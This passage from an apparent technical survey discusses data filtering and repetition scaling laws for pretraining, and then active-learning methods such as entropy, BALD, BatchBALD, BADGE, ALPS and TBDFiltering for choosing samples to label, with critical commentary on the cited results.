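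A label-dependent score can fail when the answer is partly unpredictable. Suppose 1,000 examples have almost the same input, but 800 are labeled "yes" and 200 "no". A good model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, so its error is 0.2 on each "yes" and 0.8 on each "no". A filter that keeps the hardest 20% keeps exactly the 200 "no" examples, and a model trained on them learns the wrong answer. In a simulation by Ayed and Hayou, keeping 20% of the data likewise swapped the labels on the two sides of the boundary.

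Scores that ignore labels, such as distance from a cluster centre, don't reverse the answers, but the model still learns nothing about the regions the filter removes.

Their remedy is to choose part of the selection at random and give those examples more weight. In the example, a developer with a budget of 200 could take the 180 hardest examples and 20 random ones from the remaining 820. Each random example then represents 41 of the 820 and gets a weight of 41. On average, the weighted totals are 800 "yes" and 200 "no", as in the pool. But a few heavily weighted examples make training noisier, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the method does not always beat random selection.

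The proofs do not establish which selection rate is too low. Ayed and Hayou take their figure of 30% from earlier experiments, in which most scores did worse than random selection at or below that rate. The proofs also assume that a model is evaluated on the same distribution as the pool. Developers who filter web text often want to model a better distribution than the pool's, so shifting the distribution can be the purpose of the filter. The proofs are a good reason to distrust very low selection rates, but not to reject filtering.

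### The cost of rereading

A few passes over the same text cost little. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − exp(−R/R*))

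U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With 10 billion unique tokens, 4 passes are worth about 37 billion new tokens instead of 40 billion, and 16 passes are worth about 105 billion instead of 160 billion. By this formula, no number of passes over those 10 billion tokens is worth more than 160 billion new tokens.

The formula has no term for harm, although too many passes can make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

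P · R · N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Suppose developers plan four passes over a corpus, then filter out half of it and train for just as long. R rises from 3 to 7 and N/U doubles, so the penalty becomes about 4.7 times as large.

In one test, Lovelace and colleagues applied the standard scaling law, which counts repeated tokens as new, to 500 million unique tokens. When they doubled the compute, the recommended model went from 390 million parameters and 8 passes to 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and perplexity worsened from 18.95 to 20.44. Their own law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes for the larger budget, which gave a perplexity of 17.73. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* had recommended the opposite, smaller models with more passes.

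Stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising, cut the penalty by about 70%.

### Filter strength and training length

A filter should be stricter when another pass over the best data improves the model more than a first pass over the next best data. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) measured this tradeoff for CLIP models with a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A common filter from the LAION project kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images.

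When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points, even though the model saw each filtered pair ten times. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three to four times for the model trained on the unfiltered pool.

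Goyal and colleagues describe the value of a group of examples by a number b that shrinks with each pass:

bₖ₊₁ = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen the examples, and τ is the number of passes after which b halves. They ranked the pool with another score and fitted b and τ separately for each tenth. The best tenth started with nearly twice the value of the fourth-best, but after four passes it was worth less than the fourth-best's starting value. They used the fitted b and τ to predict the best selection rate without training on any combination of tenths. The predicted rate was 10% for training on up to 100 million pairs, 20% from 100 million to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

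These thresholds apply to one pool of 128 million pairs. With a larger pool, the same amount of training would repeat each example fewer times, so the unfiltered data would overtake the filtered data later. CLIP learns by comparing the examples in a batch with each other, which may make repetition less harmful than it is for language models.

### Repeating filtered text

Several studies have found that good filtered text is worth repeating when training language models. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens. Training for almost two passes over the quarter of C4 with the lowest perplexity under a Wikipedia-trained model improved average results on 19 tasks. Removing all passages with overlapping text left 21 billion tokens, and training for four passes over those did not help.

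More passes over filtered data can be worthwhile if the weight decay is raised. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned mainly with rules, with DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier ranks highest. With higher weight decay, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over RefinedWeb. Repetition still lowered the score compared with using more of DCLM-Baseline once. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 55.0 after one pass over DCLM-Baseline. After ten passes over a tenth as much of it, the model scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double that.

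Developers can also repeat only the best documents. When Fang and colleagues had trillions of tokens to choose from and needed 138 billion, extra copies of the best documents did not help. When they had only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, a model trained on up to five copies of the better documents scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for one trained on evenly repeated documents. The difference is small but fits the idea that extra copies help when good text is scarce.

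German has much less web text than English, which makes the choice more pressing. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) used classifiers to select coherent, informative and educational German pages, keeping 5% of the documents, or 28 billion tokens. The table gives the average score across six tests for 350-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
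|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages only | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Strict selection | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another group's strict selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strict selection kept its lead when training was doubled to 7.2 passes, and its lead was slightly larger with a 1-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest on easy school science questions, which are close to what an educational filter selects for. The last row shows that repetition doesn't make up for a poor filter. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the result in that row to the weaker models the filter's developers used to rate the pages.

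Some developers now plan to repeat training data. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models whose first training stage consists of four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text.

### Training on everything

All of these comparisons limit the amount of training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked instead which dataset gives the best model when computation is unlimited. For a dataset D they look for

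L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

Researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, drawn from a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens. They averaged the loss over three kinds of cleaner text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts. They applied five filters to the smallest sample.

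| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left of 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered sample than on data from the first four filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filters after enough passes, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss of all, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. This is surprising because most of the sample fails the English filter, while the test text is English. At low compute, however, the unfiltered sample was the worst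 of the six choices.

DCLM-Baseline left so little text that the comparison might seem unfair, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still performed better.

They then deliberately added two kinds of junk. The first was random strings made from 10,000 invented words, which did little harm to larger models. The second was more web pages, with their words in random order. For a model with 330 million parameters, adding up to several times the original sample in shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens. Only the largest addition, eight times the sample, had not yet helped when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

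The model got worse at predicting the first token of a document, because no earlier text indicates whether the page is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can separate different kinds of text, and prove that this happens in a simplified linear model. Text that looks trustworthy but is wrong would be more dangerous. When Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages on exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

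### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

Larger pools require much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than RefinedWeb. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model with the 10-billion-token pool, it never happened.

Mohri and colleagues extended these crossing points to the full 240 trillion tokens, once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four passes over the pool. Both methods gave about 10³⁰ operations, which is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for current frontier pre-training and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

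The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, 10³⁰ operations with 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes over the pool. Four passes with the same compute would mean about 170 trillion parameters, which is a very different training run. Each fit also has at most five points, one per model size, and extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested.

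Duplicates add another uncertainty because they could move the crossing point. Large random samples of the web contain more copies of the same page than small ones do. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files. The full pool therefore holds less new text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues mention the issue but do not expect it to change their general conclusion.

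### How far the no-filter result goes

None of the five filters used perplexity. A filter that keeps the middle half of the perplexity ranking removes much less text than RefinedWeb does, and developers usually apply it after other cleaning. The general argument still applies, since any deleted text might teach a large enough model something. But these experiments don't show when that would happen for a perplexity filter, and the extrapolation covers only RefinedWeb.

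Relying mainly on loss is a smaller problem here than in other studies. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on text cleaner than the pool, which if anything favoured the filters, whereas held-out text from the pool would have favoured the unfiltered sample. Loss can still disagree with task results, as it did for Ankner and colleagues, but here three question-answering tests showed roughly the same trends as the loss, with much more noise.

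The assumption of unlimited computation matters most. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on only 87 million tokens of RefinedWeb text has far too little data for its size, so it soon gains nothing from further passes. Most developers are in the opposite position, with more text than they have the compute to train on. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computation is the limiting factor.

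### Choosing a filter with a fixed budget

The studies conflict less when the amount of training is measured in passes over the larger, less filtered dataset.

| Study | Share kept by strict filter | Passes over larger dataset | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 5% of documents | under 1 | Strict filter |
| Fang and colleagues | 10% | 1 | Strict filter, with more weight decay |
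| Goyal and colleagues | 10% | 1 | Strict filter |
| Goyal and colleagues | 10% | over 3.5 | Larger dataset |
| Mohri and colleagues, 10-billion-token pool, 1B model | 13% | over 10 | Larger dataset |

A developer who can afford less than one pass over the pool should therefore filter, and can work out how strictly. If the pool has S tokens, the training run has T tokens, and the model can make k passes before repetition hurts, the selection rate should be at least

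r = T / (k · S)

With a pool of 10 trillion tokens and at most k = 4 passes over the selected data, a training run of 2 trillion tokens can keep as little as 5% of the pool, while a run of 20 trillion must keep at least 50%. Four passes is a cautious limit. Seven to ten have worked with good filters, and stronger weight decay raises the limit, but it is lower for models that are large relative to their data.

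Small trial runs can hide how much a filter will make the full run repeat text. If developers test a 1% filter by training on 10 billion tokens from that 10-trillion-token pool, no text repeats and the filter may look excellent. In the 20-trillion-token run, the same filter would mean 200 passes over the text it keeps. Developers can reproduce that repetition in the trial by shrinking the pool by the same factor as the training run. A random sample would lose most of the duplicates, so Fang and colleagues keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole.

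## How do uncertainty scores choose samples to label?

Developers rank samples by the current model's uncertainty, and people or a stronger model label the most uncertain ones. Training on each new batch of labels changes the model and therefore the ranking, so labeling usually proceeds in rounds.

### The active learning loop

1. Label a small seed set, usually chosen at random.
2. Train a model on everything labelled so far.
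3. Score every unlabelled sample with an acquisition function, the formula that ranks them.
4. Buy labels for the samples with the best scores.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) started with 100 random samples and added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels per round. Small batches keep the scores up to date, but collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 100 takes 100 rounds of training and scoring instead of one. Labellers also have to wait between rounds. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) give the example of a medical specialist who has to wait for the model to retrain after labelling each scan.

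Acquisition functions are hard to tune. A developer can try five learning rates on the same labelled data, but trying five acquisition functions would require five different sets of labels. Ash and colleagues therefore want a method that works without tuning.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Let p₁ be the model's highest class probability for a sample and p₂ the second highest. Three common acquisition functions use only the predicted probabilities:

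- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the highest values come first.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the smallest values come first.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over all classes, and the highest values come first.

With two classes, all three give the same ranking, which is the one Lewis and Gale used. With three or more, they can disagree:

| Sample | Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
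|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

Margin selects A because the model gives its two most likely classes nearly equal probabilities. Least confidence and entropy select B because the model gives some probability to almost every class. Labeling A would do more to help the model distinguish two easily confused classes.

Uncertainty scores depend on the model's probabilities, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence would do little harm if it raised every top probability in the same way, because only the order of the scores matters. The ranking fails when the model is more confident about some of its mistakes than about some of its correct answers.

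### Disagreement between models

A prediction of 50/50 can mean that the model hasn't learned the answer or that the answer is a coin toss. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that entropy sampling can keep asking about coin tosses. Their alternative, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), considers the many parameter settings θ that are plausible given the labelled data D. It looks for the sample x whose label y would most reduce the uncertainty about θ:

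H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

Computing this directly is impractical. A network has too many parameters, and with 100,000 candidates and ten classes there would be a million possible updates to work out. But the quantity is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so it also equals

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

This is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It involves only entropies over labels. Here are three cases with two models and a yes-or-no label:

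| "Yes", model 1 | "Yes", model 2 | Entropy of average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is 50/50 for all of these samples, so entropy sampling ranks them equally. When both models predict 50/50, neither label would favor one model over the other, so the score is 0. When they confidently disagree, the label shows which model is right, so the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit.

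RHO-LOSS also subtracts a term to cancel unpredictability in the data but, unlike BALD, it needs the label. BALD is also close to query by committee, an earlier method that selects samples for labelling when two classifiers disagree about them. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), BALD is the same quantity as the one used in one version of query by committee.

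BALD gives high scores to samples whose labels would narrow down the model's parameters, even if those samples are unlike any data the model will later be used on. Houlsby and colleagues designed it this way because developers may not know the test data in advance.

### Where the models come from

Training one network gives a developer only one setting of θ. To get more, the developer can train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Dropout takes less compute because it uses a single network and randomly switches off parts of it. Each pass over a sample switches off different parts, so the predictions vary as if they came from different models.

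Kirsch and colleagues used ten dropout passes in some of their experiments, which is easy with a small image classifier. One pass over a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it once, so ten passes take over three times as much. An ensemble of ten models needs the same computation for scoring, plus ten training runs per round. With a model of billions of parameters and a large pool, computing the scores can cost more than the labels they save.

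### Why the top of the ranking repeats itself

Near-copies of a sample get about the same uncertainty score as the original. A batch of the highest-scoring samples can therefore contain many near-copies, even though labeling one would resolve the uncertainty about all of them.

Kirsch and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added two copies of every image to the training set and put slight noise on all the images. When BALD selected images to label in batches of ten, it did worse than random selection.

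BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole. Suppose two models confidently disagree about a sample and about its near-copy. BALD scores each at ln 2, so the pair gets 2 ln 2. But both labels will be "yes" or both will be "no", so together they provide only ln 2 of information, which is the score BatchBALD gives the pair. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD.

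The method builds the batch one sample at a time, which guarantees a score at least 63% as high as the best possible batch's. Ten samples with ten classes have 10 billion possible label combinations, too many to compute the score exactly, so after about the fourth sample Kirsch and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 random combinations.

**Core-set selection**, which Sener and Savarese proposed in 2018, spreads the labels over the embedding space without using uncertainty scores. It repeatedly picks the sample furthest from its nearest labelled or chosen neighbour. Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with a labelled sample at 0 and unlabelled ones at 1, 5, 5.1 and 9. The method picks 9 and then 5. It picks 5.1 last because that sample is only 0.1 from the one at 5.

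Experiments cited in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) suggest that this can beat uncertainty scores in neural networks, but it depends on good embeddings. Ash and colleagues found that it often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network's design didn't suit images.

**BADGE**, the method of Ash and colleagues, combines uncertainty and variety in one list of numbers. It takes the model's preferred class ŷ as if it were the true label and computes the gradient of the loss for the network's last layer. For class i, the gradient is

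gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ]) · z

where z is the sample's embedding and 1[i = ŷ] is 1 for the preferred class and 0 otherwise. If z has length 1, the gradient has length 0.70 for sample A above, 0.73 for B, and only 0.02 for a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The true label could only give a gradient at least as long, so the length is a cautious estimate of how much the label would change the model.

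BADGE then picks samples one by one at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a sample's gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen. A near-copy of a chosen sample has almost the same gradient, so BADGE is very unlikely to pick it. Samples the model is confident about all have gradients near zero, whatever their content, so their gradients lie close together and BADGE picks few of them.

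Ash and colleagues compared seven methods across three network designs, seven datasets and three batch sizes. Variety often mattered more in early rounds and uncertainty in later ones, and BADGE generally performed about as well as the leading method. However, its gradients are long because they contain one copy of the embedding per class. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, an embedding of 1,000 numbers would produce a gradient of 100 million numbers.

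**Density-weighted sampling** multiplies a sample's uncertainty by its density, for instance the sum of its similarities to the rest of the pool. It favours samples in dense regions, unlike Sachdeva and colleagues' sampler, which favoured isolated documents. An unusual sample with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a density of 2 scores 1.2, while a more typical one with an uncertainty of 0.4 and a density of 40 scores 16. Labelling the typical sample will probably help with many similar ones.

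The weighting alone doesn't make a batch diverse, because the typical sample's near-copies also score about 16 and would rank at the top with it. The developer has to lower the scores of samples close to those already picked, or take only the highest-scoring sample from each cluster.

### The cold start

Before a classifier is trained on any labels, its probabilities come from random weights, so its uncertainty scores are meaningless. A handful of labels improve the scores only slightly. In *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020) tested several methods on medical abstracts with ten rounds of 100 labels. Entropy sampling gave the lowest accuracy, which they attribute to uninformative scores in the early rounds.

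Their remedy, ALPS, replaces the classifier's uncertainty with the loss of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. It needs no labels:

1. Run each sentence through BERT and record the loss on a random 15% of its tokens, with zeros for the other positions.
2. Scale each sentence's list of losses to the same length and group the lists into as many clusters as there are labels to buy.
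3. Label the sentence nearest to each cluster centre.

Without the clusters, ALPS would pick only the most unusual sentences, and many of them would be similar. ALPS gave higher accuracy than the alternatives in the early rounds on three datasets. On the medical abstracts, it matched BADGE's accuracy and took 24 minutes per round instead of 70. The differences between methods had shrunk by the later rounds. Choosing all 1,000 sentences at once worked about as well as choosing them in ten rounds, so developers can skip the repeated rounds.

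It's less clear why ALPS works. It treats two sentences as similar if BERT had high losses at the same positions, regardless of the words there, and it chooses the positions to count at random. The clusters may partly reflect this random choice.

Synthetic data offers another way to start. Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio (2026), in *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation*, trained a model to match words in a Latin passage with words in the older text it borrows from. They generated 25,000 artificial pairs of passages by copying, inflecting and replacing words, which gave them correct labels for free. They then ranked real pairs by the share of words for which the model's probability was below 0.8. (A count instead of a share would have favoured long passages.)

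With 200 corrected pairs, the model scored 84.6, about the same as the 84.4 it reached with every annotated training pair. The reduction in labeling was modest, because each training set held only about 700 pairs. With 200 pairs, uncertainty sampling beat random selection only if the model had first trained on the artificial pairs; otherwise, random selection was better.

### Choosing documents to grade for a corpus filter

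Quality filters also need labels. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to extract text suitable for elementary school from the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu. They estimated that grading the whole corpus with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, would cost about $46 million, so they had a language model grade a subset and trained two classifiers on the grades. The fast classifier rated documents first, and the second, which cost 50 times as much to run, then checked about 266 million of them.

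The grades on the subset determine which of the other documents the filter keeps, so the choice of documents to grade matters. A random sample of web pages will include many obvious cases, while uncertainty sampling would use more of the available grades on pages the classifier can't yet classify with confidence.

*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar et al., 2025) uses a small classifier's uncertainty to decide which texts a 27-billion-parameter language model labels. The method draws a text at random, scores it with the classifier, and accepts it for labelling with probability 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the classifier's top probability. A text with a p₁ of 0.6 has a 40% chance of being accepted, and one with a p₁ of 0.97 has a 3% chance. This avoids scoring the whole pool in every round.

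One classifier accepted 18% of the public comments it drew, so it had to score only about 137 to fill a batch of 25, instead of all 125,179. Another type of classifier was so confident about nearly every comment that it accepted only 0.2% and had to score about 12,500.

The randomness adds variety but also selects some easy texts for labeling. If the classifier's top probability is 0.97 for 90% of the texts in a pool and 0.5 for the rest, about 35% of the accepted texts will come from the 0.97 group.

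Uncertainty can also be used to choose whether a language model or an expert labels a sample. *HyPAC* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the model's label when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and asks an expert otherwise. Using a calibration set with both model and expert labels, the procedure picks the highest threshold that keeps an upper bound on the error within a chosen limit.

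*Metric Match* (2026) presents a way to check a language model used as a grader. It chooses texts for people to grade so that the measured agreement between them and the model is close to the true agreement. Choosing only the texts the model is unsure about would probably make the measured agreement too low.

### TBDFiltering

Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, choose which documents to grade with a tree of clusters instead of a classifier's uncertainty. The researchers, who work at Google, embed each document, cutting long ones into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. They then merge each chunk with its most similar neighbour, merge the resulting clusters in the same way, and repeat this for five rounds. The grading starts at the top of the tree:

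1. Draw 100 chunks at random from a cluster and have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade each from 0 to 5.
2. Average the grades and divide by 5.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, keep the whole cluster. If it is below a lower threshold, discard the whole cluster.
4. Otherwise, split the cluster into its branches and repeat the procedure for each.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, and a pool of 100,000 pages averages 0.4. The pool splits into recipes averaging 0.7, advertisements averaging 0.1 and forum posts averaging 0.4. The method keeps the recipes, discards the advertisements and splits the forum posts into repair advice at 0.65, which it keeps, and chat at 0.15, which it discards. Sorting all 100,000 pages this way takes 600 grades. In general, if the method ends with K clusters, it needs at most 2 × K × 100 grades.

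A middling average always means that a cluster is mixed when grades are yes or no, but a uniform cluster can also have one when grades run from 0 to 5. For example, if every page in a cluster gets a 2, the average is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method would keep splitting the cluster and requesting more grades that are all 2.

The averages are also less exact than Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest. They estimate that averaging 100 grades gives an error of roughly 0.01, but the standard error is 0.05 for a cluster with half 0s and half 5s. The thresholds were only 0.1 apart with one of their two grading prompts.

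They trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 172 billion tokens, choosing the documents with the best scores from C4, the Pile or FineWeb. Compared with unfiltered text from the same pool, the filter raised results on eight tasks by 1–5% in relative terms. For FineWeb, where the selection kept only about 4% of the tokens, the average scores were:

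| Selection from FineWeb | 270M | 1B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.4 | 44.2 | 48.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 39.2 | 45.3 | 50.2 |
| TBDFiltering, educational prompt | 41.0 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| TBDFiltering, general prompt | 41.2 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

Two tests account for most of the largest model's gain with the educational prompt. Its score on ARC, a school science test, rose from 37.9 to 47.3, and its score on a test of elementary science facts rose from 22.2 to 27.6, which is close to the 25 expected from guessing. Its scores on the other six tests rose by 0.3 points on average.

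The C4 results are harder to interpret. C4 has 173 billion tokens by the paper's count, so selecting the best 172 billion would keep 99% of the corpus. Average scores still rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Unless the filtered runs trained repeatedly on a smaller selection, that gain must have come from something other than removing bad documents, such as chance differences between runs.

None of these experiments compares the tree's choice of documents with random labelling. The study includes unfiltered models trained on random documents, but no filter trained on the same number of grades for randomly chosen documents. The FineWeb-Edu classifier can't fill this gap because it learned from another language model's grades, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison with it inconclusive. The gains are therefore evidence for the filter as a whole, but they don't show whether using the tree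 to choose documents for grading helped.

The experiments also don't show that the tree saves money. It used grades for under 10% of the chunks, but FineWeb has about 6 billion chunks, so it could need as many as 600 million grades. By comparison, *GneissWeb* (2025) trained a quality classifier on 400,000 documents.

The best evidence for the tree is that grades varied less within clusters than across the whole corpus, and least in the smallest clusters. But some of that decrease is automatic, because a cluster of two pages can have at most two different grades.

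### Text without a list of labels

When the label is a written answer, the model doesn't output class probabilities to compare. Averaging the entropy over the answer's tokens is easy, but it mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. For example, a model may split its probability between "1932" and "It opened in 1932", which raises the entropy even though both answers give the same year.

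Developers can instead sample several answers and group those that mean the same. If eight of ten differently worded answers give the year as 1932 and two give 1934, the entropy over meanings is 0.50. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. This requires generating ten answers per candidate. It also only makes sense for questions with a definite answer, because a model that writes ten different poems on request isn't necessarily unsure how to write one.

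Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, avoid sampling answers. They choose texts for fine-tuning by how much information the tokens would add about the model's last layer. The exact calculation involves a table with about 100 million rows and columns, so they use a simpler lower bound. Let V be a matrix that starts as the identity, and let xⱼ be the embedding of the text before token j. Each step adds the text with the largest value of

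log det( V + Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ )

and then adds that text's sum to V. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the first text chosen has a single embedding, (1, 0). The determinant is now 2. Another text with the same embedding would raise it to 3, and one with (0, 1) would raise it to 4, so the method picks the new direction. The score therefore discourages repeats without a separate clustering step, much like Ma and colleagues' leverage scores.

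This score measures coverage more than uncertainty, even though it comes from information theory. The simplification removes the model's predicted probabilities, so a text can score high even if the model predicts every token in it correctly. Long texts also tend to score higher, because every token adds to the sum. If nobody has written the answers yet, a developer can embed only the questions.

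## Does labelling uncertain samples beat labelling random ones?

Labelling uncertain samples often beats labelling random ones when a classifier already has a fair number of labels and the model that selects the samples also learns from them. It can do worse than labelling random samples when there are few labels or when the pool holds many samples that the model cannot learn.

In theory, labelling uncertain samples can require far fewer labels than labelling random ones. Suppose a classifier has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 and every label is correct. A developer who always labels the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten labels locate the threshold to within about 0.001. Random points would take roughly a thousand labels. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give the error after n labels as about 2⁻ⁿ with active learning and 1/n with random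 selection. The measured gains are far smaller on real tasks, which have many dimensions and some wrong labels.

### Gains on tables, comments and road scenes

*Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) compared 17 strategies on 26 tabular datasets with two classes. Each run started with labels for 20 random samples and continued until the whole pool had labels. The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and the score was its accuracy averaged over the run.

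Uncertainty sampling had the best average on 18 of the 26 datasets. On those 18, it beat random selection by 0.02 to 3.0 points, with a median of about 1 point. Every strategy ends with the same labels, so the averages understate the benefit partway through a run. Ten of the 17 strategies, some much more elaborate than uncertainty sampling, had no clear advantage over random selection.

Lu and colleagues also searched for a near-ideal labelling order by checking possible choices against the test set. On a heart-disease dataset, that order averaged 89.3%, compared with 81.6% for uncertainty sampling and 80.5% for random selection. Part of this gap is out of reach because real methods can't use the test labels to choose samples.

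Luccioli and colleagues found larger savings in a 2025 study where a language model supplied the labels. The table shows how many labels three kinds of classifier needed to reach 90% accuracy on public comments sent to the US Federal Reserve.

| Classifier | Labels, uncertainty-based | Labels, random |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 875 | 2,075 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,825 | over 6,275 |
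| Linear discriminant analysis | 2,250 | over 6,275 |

A fourth classifier, a random forest, needed about as many labels with uncertainty sampling as with random sampling. But it reached 80% balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight, with 1,200 labels from uncertainty sampling, compared with more than 6,275 from random sampling. Uncertain samples often lie near the boundaries of small categories, so uncertainty sampling finds more of their members. The comparison somewhat favors uncertainty sampling, because the paper reports only accuracy levels that uncertainty sampling reached within the budget.

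Companies report bigger gains, but over baselines other than random sampling. NVIDIA's *What Is Active Learning?* reports that, in tests on detectors for self-driving cars, actively selected data raised precision three times as much as manually selected data for pedestrians and 4.4 times as much for bicycles. These ratios don't show how large the improvements were, and images chosen by hand may work better or worse than random ones.

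The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google Research post about an even larger reduction. Google replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds on samples near the model's decision boundary. A model with 3.25 billion parameters then showed 55–65% higher agreement with experts. But a model trained on expert labels should agree with experts more, whichever samples the experts label. Only a comparison with expert labels on random samples could separate the effect of selection from the effect of better labels.

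### No gain on questions about images

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. It used two large datasets, VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 human-written questions and 3,130 possible answers, and GQA, with 900,000 machine-generated questions and 1,842 possible answers. In case having so many possible answers hindered active learning, the paper also tested two small subsets of VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, each with 4,000 to 5,000 questions and 20 possible answers.

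The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pre-trained on images and text. The selection methods were least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which compared questions, images or both. The paper counts eight methods, apparently including random selection. Each run began with labels for 5–50% of the pool, added another 10% per round, and retrained the model each time.

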